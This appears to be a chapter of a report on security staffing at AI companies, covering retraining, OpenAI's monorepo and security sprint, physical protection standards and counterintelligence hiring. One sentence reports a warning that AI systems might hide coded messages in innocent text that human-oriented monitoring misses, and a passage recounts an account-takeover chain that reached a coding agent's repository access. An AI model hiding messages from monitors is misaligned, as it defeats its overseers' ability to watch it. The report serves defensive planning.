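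Many software companies keep most of their code in one shared repository, or monorepo, which lets an engineer change a function and everything that depends on it together. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that the drawback is weaker isolation between projects than separate repositories provide. It also describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to OpenAI's internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. They combined two critical flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of these employees had an environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with access to the repository. The researchers submitted one harmless proposed change and then stopped. For a security engineer, the case means that anyone who takes over an employee's account also gains every permission the employee has given to an agent.

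AI agents also increase the amount of code to protect. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's model Claude writes about 80% of the code it merges, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Clinton cites Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose a change once took nine days to write and one day to review for security. If writing becomes eight times faster, the total falls from ten days to just over two, so the whole process is only 4.7 times faster, and review takes up almost half of the time instead of a tenth. A company that wants the full benefit has to speed up review too, so its security engineers will spend less time reading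 individual changes and more time building automatic checks.

### Who retrains faster

80,000 Hours argues that a security expert can learn the necessary AI faster than an AI expert can learn security. If this is right, AI companies should recruit from the many people who already protect banks, cloud services and governments, and those people should apply now instead of retraining first. The evidence supports some of the argument's four premises better than others.

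One premise is that most security posts require only a modest, mainly conceptual knowledge of AI, which people can teach themselves or learn on the job. Anthropic's hiring guide fits this premise, as it lists the interview stages for security engineers as coding, system design, discussion of a past technical project, technical deep dives and references, with no stage specifically on machine learning. The courses 80,000 Hours suggests are also short, and one is a week-long bootcamp.

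Another premise is that security takes much longer to learn, because the habit of looking for ways a system could fail comes only with practice. Many security professionals would agree. However, 80,000 Hours gives no figures for how long either kind of retraining takes, and no published study appears to have measured it.

80,000 Hours also says the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to acquire this habit. But urgency is a reason to choose whichever group learns faster, so this premise supports the argument only if the previous two premises are true.

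The last premise is that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on experience of security. Some do not realise that their ideas overlap with existing security work. A security expert who joined them would bring that experience and might save them from reinventing things. This would be a good reason to hire security people even if both groups learned equally fast. It applies best to small research organisations, because the security team at a frontier company already consists of security people and may well lack knowledge of AI instead.

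The argument also compares the small amount of AI that a security specialist would have to learn for a security post with all the security that an AI researcher would have to learn for it. Someone who already has the main skill for a job needs less retraining, so an AI researcher would be quicker to prepare for a research post that involved a little security. The conclusion therefore holds for posts that are mainly about security, and how far it applies to the shortage depends on how many of the hard-to-fill posts are of that kind.

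Firmware and network security posts are clearly open to people without AI experience. A flaw in a server's firmware works the same way whether the server runs a language model or a payroll system. One advertisement for a firmware security engineer lists AI infrastructure work only as a preferred qualification, alongside contributions to open-source security projects.

Other jobs need much more knowledge of how AI systems run. Thiergart lists several open engineering problems for SL5, including how to radically simplify the software that trains models and whether companies could still run models for customers at that level. Every extra component gives attackers another way in, but only someone who knows why a component is there can tell whether the company can do without it. Monitoring an AI system that might act against its owner raises similar difficulties. 80,000 Hours warns that AI systems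 might hide coded messages in innocent-looking text, and that monitoring designed for human employees might miss them.

For this kind of work, Chaver wants people with in-depth experience of machine-learning systems, especially infrastructure and hardware. Some of them will be AI infrastructure engineers who have to learn security, a route 80,000 Hours considers slower. The two sources disagree less than this suggests, because AI infrastructure work mostly requires knowledge of networks, storage and processors. Cloud security engineers and engineers who keep training runs going already have much of that knowledge. Both have less to learn than a cryptographer who has never run a cluster or a researcher who designs models but doesn't run the machines.

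The 80,000 Hours argument is therefore convincing for most jobs on an AI company's security teams, but doubtful for the smaller number of people who redesign how companies train and run models. 80,000 Hours seems to accept some of this, since it counts people who know both security and machine learning among the scarcest. If security experts could easily learn machine learning deeply at work, such people should not stay rare for long.

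### OpenAI's shared code and its reassigned engineers

In August 2026, OpenAI moved many engineers without a security background onto security work, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers in the past, but an AI agent can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

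Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises the same investigation and adds a complaint from three of the sources. They said that researchers' changes to the internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through regular security reviews.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or their weights. One of Reuters' sources confirmed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also says that it now reviews the internal tools periodically. Both accounts could be accurate, since the sources were largely describing past practice and OpenAI was describing current practice. Outsiders still cannot tell how many valuable methods an ordinary engineer at OpenAI can read about. Hacktron's researchers could not tell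 from their test either, because they reached the monorepo but deliberately did not read the source code.

If OpenAI wanted each engineer to see only the code their work requires, somebody would first have to establish which team owns each part of the repository. Build engineers would then separate the parts so that each team could still compile and test its program without seeing everyone else's code. Identity specialists would write the new permissions, including separate ones for coding agents, and detection engineers would set up alerts for accounts that suddenly read a lot of unfamiliar code. Researchers would have to say which ideas are sensitive, because a security specialist hired from a bank would not recognise a valuable training trick.

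Most of these tasks require good software engineering and familiarity with OpenAI's systems, and few need a cryptographer or a hardware specialist. An experienced outsider could design the permissions but would need help from existing staff to avoid disrupting their work. OpenAI could therefore do much of this repair with engineers it already had.

According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that 25% of its product engineers took part in its previous security sprint, a short campaign to find and fix weaknesses. If both figures refer to the same event, as seems likely, many of the engineers may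 have returned to their old jobs afterwards. The job titles also differ, as production engineers usually keep live systems running while product engineers build features.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes what appears to be this sprint. The company declared an internal "code red" and brought together more than 250 people from its security, applied and research departments to work on over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents wrote the patches and took over more of the routine work as the sprint went on, while people handled exceptions and checked results. Finding the right team to fix a problem took effort at first, and reviewers accepted 90.6% of the automatic assignments only after OpenAI improved its records.

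The sprint qualifies the claim that security takes years to learn. Product engineers who knew the software and had help from specialists and AI tools evidently did useful security work almost immediately. But they were fixing individual flaws, and OpenAI's account does not mention splitting up the monorepo or redesigning access permissions. A few weeks of patching would not prepare an engineer to design defences against a state.

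A company that wants hundreds of people within weeks will use its own staff even if the labour market is full of good candidates, because recruitment takes months and newcomers do not know the code. The reassignment therefore does not prove that OpenAI could not find security engineers elsewhere. It suggests that the supply of engineers was not the only limit on this work, since OpenAI already employed people who could do it and could presumably have moved them earlier. This fits the sources' complaint that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

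OpenAI did look outside the company for more specialised skills. It had earlier announced in *Security on the path to AGI* that it was expanding its security programme and looking for engineers in several areas. For its next sprint, OpenAI is bringing in researchers from Cathedral, a security company, to attack its systems with "differentiated expertise and approaches". EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also plans to raise its rewards for outsiders who find critical flaws by more than four times. These steps suggest that a company with enough money can hire skilled attackers for a short project. They do not show whether the same people would accept a permanent job. The higher rewards could mean either that such people are hard to attract or that OpenAI wants more of them to look for flaws.

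### Advertised posts and staffing shares

Job advertisements give some idea of what companies pay and expect. In early 2026 Anthropic offered a base salary of $300,000 to $405,000, plus equity, for work on operating-system security. The skills it listed included secure boot, memory encryption, and finding and exploiting software flaws. On 10 July it advertised *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026), a job attacking the company's own hardware to find weaknesses, at $320,000 to $405,000. The qualifications include five or more first-author talks at leading security conferences, which few security engineers have given. For the firmware job mentioned earlier, the employer prefers at least eight years in systems security, five of them on firmware and hardware.

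These salaries are well above the $200,000 to $250,000 that RAND reported for the best cybersecurity people in 2014, although inflation accounts for a good part of the difference and the figures leave out equity. Both of Anthropic's ranges end at $405,000, which looks more like a standard pay band than the result of bidding for a particular speciality. If so, we cannot infer from advertised pay whether hardware attackers are scarcer than operating-system engineers. Any difference would probably be in equity or individually negotiated terms, which Anthropic does not publish.

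The dates are not much more informative. Anthropic was still updating the hardware post on 21 August, six weeks after it first appeared, but that is not long for a senior job. The experience requirements are better evidence. If a job requires eight years of systems security experience, a training programme that begins now, in 2026, cannot produce qualified candidates before the mid-2030s. Until then, companies can only hire experienced people from other employers, accept less experience or train people from related fields.

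No frontier company appears to publish the share of its staff who work on security. That figure would help show whether a company had budgeted for these specialists, especially if it separated firmware engineers from compliance staff. The available numbers are partial. Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk*, a job posting from March 2026, says the hire will build a team of four to six risk engineers, but this is one small team in a much larger department. OpenAI's 25% covers only product engineers, and its 250 people include researchers and others who presumably had different jobs before the sprint.

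## Physical security skills

OpenAI could put product engineers to work on its code within days, but few software engineers know how to shield a room or search it for microphones. Those jobs belong to physical security, which keeps intruders, hidden devices and altered equipment away from people and machines. AI companies have two different kinds of site to protect, offices and data centres. Researchers in the offices discuss their work and write it on whiteboards, so a spy there is mostly after methods. The data centres hold the model weights and have few permanent staff, but technicians, builders and deliveries come and go constantly.

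### Where ordinary guarding falls short

Corporate guards mostly deal with trespassers and thieves. According to RAND, robbers broke into a Chicago data centre in 2007, overpowered the guard and stole servers worth thousands of dollars, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Better fences and cameras help against this kind of crime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to stop the theft of AI chips if the countries involved could monitor them jointly. It adds that preventing the theft of weights is probably much harder.

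A spy may break in to plant a device rather than to steal something. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A guard who only checks badges would let such cleaners in, and staff would find nothing missing the next morning. States can use the same method, and RAND warns that they can anonymously hire local criminals to get into an easy target at almost no risk to themselves.

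Guards also depend on electronic systems that an intruder can attack. Activists once gained access to the live feeds and archives of well over 100,000 security cameras made by Verkada. A burglar with that access could look for blind spots or switch cameras off, so guards need help from people who know computer security.

RAND's physical measures become much stricter as the attacker becomes more capable:

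| Level | Examples of what RAND asks for |
| --- | --- |
| SL2 | Cameras, alarms and guards at offices; a log of visitors to data centres |
| SL3 | Two locked or staffed barriers between the street and the machines; roughly hourly searches for intruders and monthly ones for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route in; no phones or laptops near the weights |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone; roughly weekly inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |

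At SL2, a company can rely on the building's owner to guard its offices. From SL3, RAND recommends that the company protect its data centres itself or hire a high-end professional service. A single guard post staffed day and night needs 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time guards before holidays and sick leave.

### Zoned buildings

The simplest change is to limit which areas each employee can enter. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly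 hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security.

These measures mainly protect methods, because they reduce the number of people who can overhear a conversation or read a whiteboard. They protect less against people who already work inside, such as the engineer charged with hiding the recording device that OpenAI found in an executive conference room. The tents block the view, and they also block radio signals if they are made of shielding fabric.

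The SL5 task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), goes much further. It divides a site into red zones, which contain every machine with a network path to the protected models, and black zones, which contain none. A red zone has unbroken, soundproofed walls, floor and ceiling, and normally no windows. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Most of these rules come from ICD 705, the US government's standard for building rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence.

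Contractors who build such rooms for the government already know how to soundproof them, fit alarms and seal gaps, but they have less reason to know about AI clusters. A hall full of AI chips needs far more power and cooling than a room where analysts read documents, and every pipe, duct and cable that crosses the wall is a possible leak.

The alarm rules are also hard to apply to AI data centres. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock secret material in approved containers, and within five if they don't. Staff can't lock away a running cluster, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply, and a remote data centre would need its own response force on site. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centres.

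### Searching for bugs and shielding signals

A sweep for listening devices combines a hand search with instruments that detect radio transmissions or hidden electronics. Governments have long needed people with this skill in embassies and defence offices. If an intruder is equally likely to plant a bug on any day and every sweep finds it, the bug would stay in place for an average of about 15 days with monthly sweeps and three or four days with weekly sweeps. A researcher can explain a valuable training method in one meeting, so a company that relied on sweeps alone would often find the bug too late.

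Someone who has swept embassies for bugs would still have to learn where an AI company's secrets are. The most valuable conversations may take place between junior researchers at lunch rather than in the boardroom. In a data centre, they would also need to know what a normal AI server looks like to notice an extra component.

Shielding blocks the faint signals that working electronics give off. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. Many experts think a spy could not steal a whole model this way because the weights are so large. If a signal leaked one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes to leak, while a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years. But a thief who gets a copy of the encrypted weights by another route may need only the key.

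The people who know most about controlling leaked signals work in intelligence agencies and the defence firms that supply them. Commercial data-centre staff have had little reason to learn these skills. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank review of widely used standards, found that the standards rarely recommend sufficient control of leaked signals outside classified sites. Signal specialists also have more to learn, because using leaked signals to attack AI models is new. RAND expects AI chips to be more vulnerable than older kinds of processor, but shielding engineers don't yet have a settled list of what leaks from them.

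The SL5 draft requires radio shielding, filtered power and wired connections in red zones, with shielded racks for the machines that handle weights. Some of the experts mentioned earlier doubted that shielding was worth the money. The draft partly allows for this, since the parts of ICD 705 a company must follow depend on whether it is worried only about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and the theft of methods.

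### Tampering, suppliers and maintenance staff

Tamper detection shows the owner that someone has opened or altered a machine. Stronger versions react by erasing the secrets inside. The most relevant experience is at firms that make hardware security modules, which are small, hardened computers that protect encryption keys. These firms design against attackers who drill into chips, dissolve the chips' covers with acid or freeze memory with liquid nitrogen to preserve the keys in it.

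A security module protects a few chips that do simple work. Thiergart and colleagues want similar protection around the processor cores and memory of every AI chip that handles the weights. They point out that makers of commercial AI chips leave physical attacks out of their security assumptions, so the confidential computing described in the previous section may not stop an attacker who drills into the hardware. Designers of security modules would have to learn to protect thousands of hot, fast chips that technicians regularly replace.

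Equipment may also arrive already altered. The draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical parts, and for buyers to check a sample of AI chips before accepting them. A small sample can reveal a design flaw, since every chip has it, but will probably miss a spy's changes to only a few chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 have an implant and inspectors examine 100 at random, they have less than a 10% chance of picking any of the altered chips. To have a 90% chance, they would need to examine about 2,060.

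National laboratories and defence research centres have people who can do such inspections, and large cloud operators know how to buy and track huge numbers of servers. The laboratory staff would need chip makers' help to know what a genuine AI chip looks like inside. Cloud operators may struggle to get that help because, as FAI notes, AI hardware has few suppliers and buyers have limited leverage over them.

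Maintenance staff are a risk even if they never touch an AI chip. In one of RAND's examples, attackers reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the US retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system. Data-centre construction makes the problem worse. According to the security industry's trade association, operators often open one hall while builders are still at work next door (SIA, 2025).

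Classified sites and nuclear facilities deal with this by escorting visitors, and the SL5 draft copies them. It allows only people at the highest of five internal vetting levels to enter a red zone without an escort, and requires two of them to be present at all times. A zone staffed day and night would therefore need more than eight such people full-time, plus others to accompany repair crews. Managers from nuclear sites know how to run such a system, but they would have to adapt it to clusters where a delayed repair leaves expensive chips idle. Most cloud sites, whose operators know how to keep repairs moving, were not designed to keep out intruders working for a state.

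### Isolated sites for SL5

At SL5, RAND would keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when customers are using the model. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies need government help to build sufficiently isolated sites, and suggest the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories as partners. These laboratories already protect nuclear secrets and weapons material, but their early partnerships with AI companies have focused on using AI for science, so they have less experience protecting a frontier training run.

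Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside their data centres. Under the draft standard, they can stay in cities such as San Francisco if their offices are also red zones and connect to the data centres over encrypted links. The company then needs people who can fit a shielded, soundproofed area into a city office, as well as people who can build one around a data centre. The draft leaves open how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that different red zones share.

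### The facility security officer

US defence contractors that handle classified information must appoint a facility security officer, who makes sure the site and its staff follow the government's rules. The officer handles clearance applications, trains employees and keeps the records that show the company still qualifies. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies create such posts and fill them with people who understand vetting and compliance. They expect many companies to need outside firms as well, partly to cover absences and turnover.

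AI companies can recruit these officers from an established profession, since every cleared contractor needs one. The officers would know government rules well, but most of an AI company's secrets are not classified, so they would have to help write rules for weights and training methods and persuade researchers to follow them even though secrecy law would not require it. They would also need technical colleagues, because an officer who can tell that a shielding certificate is out of date may not be able to test the shielding.

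The SL5 draft gives a similar official even more responsibility by letting the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a red zone meets the standard. RAND also considers government accreditation unnecessary. Internal certification would avoid a wait for government inspectors, but the person who decides whether a billion-dollar site may open would work for the company that wants to open it. An outside inspector would be more credible, and would add to the demand for people who can do the job.

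### Scarce or seldom measured

The evidence on hiring and pay in physical security is scant and mostly indirect. RAND, the SL5 draft and Gekker and colleagues describe the work that companies need, but not how many people can do it or what they earn. RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4, but it does not say how many should work on physical protection. The cybersecurity surveys described earlier miss most physical security jobs.

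SIA says that physical protection gets 5% or less of the budget for building many data centres, and sometimes less than 1% at the largest companies, which often cut it late in the design to save money. SIA's members sell security equipment, so it has an interest in calling this too little, and even 1% of the budget for a $2 billion building is $20 million. Still, if companies are cutting guards and barriers from their plans, their willingness to pay limits security at those sites, and training more people would not change that.

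However, IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that US data-centre operators' spending on physical assets rose by 40% between 2022 and 2024. By Arrow's reasoning, if demand keeps growing like this, posts could stay open for years even as pay rises. Long vacancies seem most likely for experienced site managers and designers, because companies can train guards much faster.

Vacancies are hard to count when nobody has fully defined the jobs. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, scheduled talks at a July 2026 workshop on three separate efforts: the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, describes a NIST draft that recommends physically isolated networks in some cases. Until such standards are settled, companies advertising for a "data-centre security manager" may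 want people with quite different skills.

Guards and facility security officers are probably not scarce in general, because other industries employ many of them. Specialists in shielding, bug sweeps and hardware inspection are more likely to be scarce, because few employers outside government have needed them and AI companies would have to compete with the agencies that trained them. But most AI companies would need these specialists in large numbers only if they decided to build for SL4 or SL5. Until they fund those posts, much of this work remains an unmet need.

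## Counterintelligence and insider-risk skills

Counterintelligence staff detect and stop intelligence operations by foreign states or rivals. Insider-risk teams look for employees and contractors who might steal, leak or sabotage, willingly or not. Catching a spy who works for the company is a job for both, since walls, guards and shielding do little to stop one. Their work overlaps because foreign intelligence services often try to get a company's secrets through someone who already has access. Most people with experience of this work gained it in an intelligence agency or the police.

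### Spotting and approaching an employee

A human-intelligence operation usually begins with spotting, when a foreign service looks for people who have access to what it wants and might have a reason to help. Research papers, conference programmes and professional profiles show who works on what. Salary records could show who is underpaid, so a spy looking for someone to recruit might find them more useful than a company's code. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about Silicon Valley's recruitment of mole-hunters, the security company Cathedral tested how well Anthropic protected such information. Its AI agent targeted the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customers and IT, and in less than 12 hours it reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about the most advanced models. Anthropic said the test had touched a limited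 set of systems and no weights or code.

An insider-risk team can't see most of this because it happens outside the company. But the team can learn which foreign groups target AI companies and how they operate, trade information with other companies and government agencies, and search the company's systems for signs of those groups.

Someone already inside the company leaves more traces. US prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, over the recorder hidden in the company's conference room. According to AsiaOne, a court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Software can flag searches like these, but an employee helping to plan a trip might make the same ones, so a person has to judge whether they fit the employee's job.

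The next step, the approach, rarely begins with a request for secrets, according to Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whose advice appears in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). An approach may begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs O'Neill lists include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets.

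IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) recounts such a meeting, which a Google AI engineer described to the New York Times. A woman approached him at a gym in New York, said she came from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious and told Google's security team, who later told him she was most likely a spy. Nobody appears to have charged her, so this remains the team's judgement.

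At this stage the insider-risk team depends on employees to report what happens to them. The team teaches employees the warning signs, gives them someone to tell, checks the stranger's story and warns anyone else the stranger might approach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to staff in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars.

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. No published numbers support this estimate, and better training could produce more reports without any increase in spying.

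Sorting such reports takes a lot of work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees US contractors with access to classified information, received more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2025, down from about 32,000 the year before. It identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreigners seeking sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700. If all the incidents came from the reports, about one report in eight led to an identified incident, up from one in twelve. The figures cover defence contractors and universities, including any AI companies among them, but most reports that an AI company's analysts receive will probably also be harmless.

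Executives are harder to protect than engineers because the security staff work for them. O'Neill says that by the time someone raises concerns, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen.

A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu says that security teams cannot veto what executives do. A former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told the same outlet's source that 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy compromising an executive. That figure is an impression, not a survey result. The lack of a veto suggests hiring more investigators would not solve this problem by itself.

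### Recruitment and false identities

A spy who has gained someone's trust can recruit them with a payment, a job offer, an appeal to loyalty or a threat. Before its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they joined. Someone who was honest when hired can therefore become a risk years later.

The allegations against Alfozan show why investigators struggle to recognise recruitment. Prosecutors say he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI company starting up in Saudi Arabia. AI engineers often get offers from competitors, and accepting one is normally legal. An investigator has to find out whether the recruiter wants the engineer's skills or the current employer's secrets, and even the engineer may not know.

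At this point the team can look for undeclared outside work, unexplained money or a sudden change in what someone reads, or it can talk to the person. Anthropic's advertisement for an insider-risk investigator mentions "sensitive interviews" with employees and others. These interviews take skill, because an innocent employee who feels accused may leave and a guilty one may destroy evidence.

A foreign intelligence service can get its own person hired instead of recruiting an existing employee. Constantin quotes a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In the quoted passage, Anthropic does not say how many applicants there were, who sent them or whether any were hired. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in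 such a filing, since investors may sue over one they left out, but Anthropic described these applications as something that had already happened.

The team's work against false applicants starts in the recruitment department. The team has to confirm that the person interviewed matches the identity document, that the former employers listed did employ them, and that the same person turns up on the first day. A recruiter can do the routine checks, but an investigator who has seen fake work histories will know which parts of a story are easy to fabricate. The company may also have to check its contractors' staff, because it has less control over how they are hired.

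### Collection, and two court cases

The last step is collection, when the insider copies documents, records conversations or passes on what they remember. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a room where executives often discussed research, product plans and dealings with government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television, apparently about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted.

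Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the room or attend meetings there, but cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. A still from 5 October, five days after OpenAI found the recorder, shows a man looking behind the television, and the charging document identifies him as Alfozan. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept watching the room, which gave it a chance to see who came back. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

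An experienced investigator who found the device would preserve it as evidence, use the video to work out when the device arrived, compare the footage with door records and bring in the FBI before the suspect learned of the discovery. An office manager might have pulled it out and asked around. The device was found quickly, within two days, but there may have been earlier recordings. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer and are still investigating what he meant to do with them.

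Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. A judge granted him $1 million bail in late November because there was too little evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent.

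KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, arguing that his extensive contact with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son left the US in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If true, this would be evidence of close ties to the Saudi state, but not evidence that he collected secrets for it.

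On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took over 2,000 pages of secret material on Google's AI infrastructure to benefit China. An FBI official called the conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

US prosecutors can prove economic espionage only by showing that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew the theft would. The charge against Alfozan concerns only the recording. An insider-risk team may be satisfied once it has stopped the leak, but a prosecutor also needs evidence of who was supposed to receive the secrets. Companies that want spies prosecuted need people who know how to build a criminal case, and former FBI agents are an obvious choice.

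Copying a document at least leaves a record, but a patient thief who took eight pages every working day could collect 2,000 in about a year without any single day looking strange. Software can compare each person's behaviour with their past behaviour and their colleagues', but analysts still have to decide which oddities matter. Records and software don't help much against someone who listens in meetings and writes things down at home, which is one reason experts worry more about human spies stealing methods than stealing weights.

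### Job requirements in 2024 and 2026

The job advertisements Huxiu describes suggest that OpenAI has greatly raised its requirements for investigators. In early 2024 it sought an "insider risk investigator". In 2026 it wants a senior global security investigator who can run complex cases for months, question people, examine suppliers and work with lawyers, HR and, if necessary, the police.

| | OpenAI, early 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
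| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post | Insider-risk investigator | Senior global security investigator | Threat-intelligence engineer |
| Experience | At least 3 years | At least 8 years | At least 5 years |
| Other requirements | Not reported | US security clearance; degree in criminal justice or cybersecurity; fluency with monitoring tools | Deep, demonstrable knowledge of a particular state or criminal hacking group; production-quality Python |
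| Pay | $140,000 to $275,000 | $230,400 to $500,000, plus equity and bonus | $320,000 to $405,000 |

The bottom of OpenAI's salary range for investigators rose by 65% and the top by 82%, but the 2026 post is more senior, which may explain some of the increase. Someone with eight years of experience might already have earned close to $275,000 in 2024, which is more than the bottom of the new range. We would need two advertisements for the same job to measure how much pay has changed.

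Anthropic's range has the same $405,000 ceiling as its posts in hardware and operating-system security, which again suggests a standard pay band.

Anthropic is also looking for the insider-risk investigator mentioned above, who would protect what the company calls its most critical assets. The advertisement lists people first among these, before data and infrastructure. The investigator would follow up technical alerts, run cases from start to finish and look into outsiders who target employees. The post calls for experience with tools that gather security logs from the whole company, tools that watch for sensitive data leaving it, and tools that flag unusual behaviour. The investigator must also use Anthropic's model Claude to speed up the work. A candidate would struggle in this job without both counterintelligence experience, such as interviewing suspects, and the technical skill to query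 logs.

OpenAI's requirement of a security clearance narrows the field further. A clearance is the US government's formal decision that a person may see classified information, and a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant. The requirement therefore excludes most investigators who learned the work in banks, drug companies or casinos, even if they have caught many dishonest employees. It may be justified if the investigator has to receive classified warnings from the FBI. If OpenAI mainly uses the clearance as a sign of good character, it could find more candidates by dropping the requirement.

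### Counting the hires

The only published figures on how many of these people AI companies employ come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Reuters published them on 12 November 2026, and Ma repeats them.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far | Growth, 2025 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 | 136% |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 | 144% |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 | Not known |

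Anthropic's hiring had grown by 56% the year before, from 9 to 14. The 2026 growth rates are slightly too low because they compare about ten and a half months with a full year. If both companies kept hiring at the same pace through December, Anthropic would reach about 38 and OpenAI about 25, increases of roughly 170% and 180%.

If each hire were independent of the others, a count of 14 would typically vary by about four either way by chance, and a count of 33 by about six. An increase from 9 to 14 could then easily be luck, but one from 14 to 33 would be quite unlikely without a real change in the rate of hiring. Hires are not really independent, since a new head of counterintelligence may bring several former colleagues. Even so, similar jumps at two companies in the same year are good evidence that both have decided to hire more.

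How fast they are hiring is much less certain, because it depends on who counts as a counterintelligence employee. An engineer who studies foreign hacking groups might count, and so might an investigator who mostly deals with leaks to journalists. If Revelio missed five people at Anthropic in 2025 because their job titles were vague, and eight of the 33 hired in 2026 do mostly ordinary cybersecurity, the true figures would be 19 in 2025 and 25 in 2026, and growth would be 32% instead of 136%. Companies may also prefer not to reveal who their counterintelligence staff are, and the staff may describe their jobs vaguely online.

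The figures also leave out how many people quit and how fast the companies grew overall. If Anthropic hired twice as many people in every role in 2026, counterintelligence's share of its staff would have grown little. Still, 33 recruits would be about a third of the entire security team that RAND suggests for SL4.

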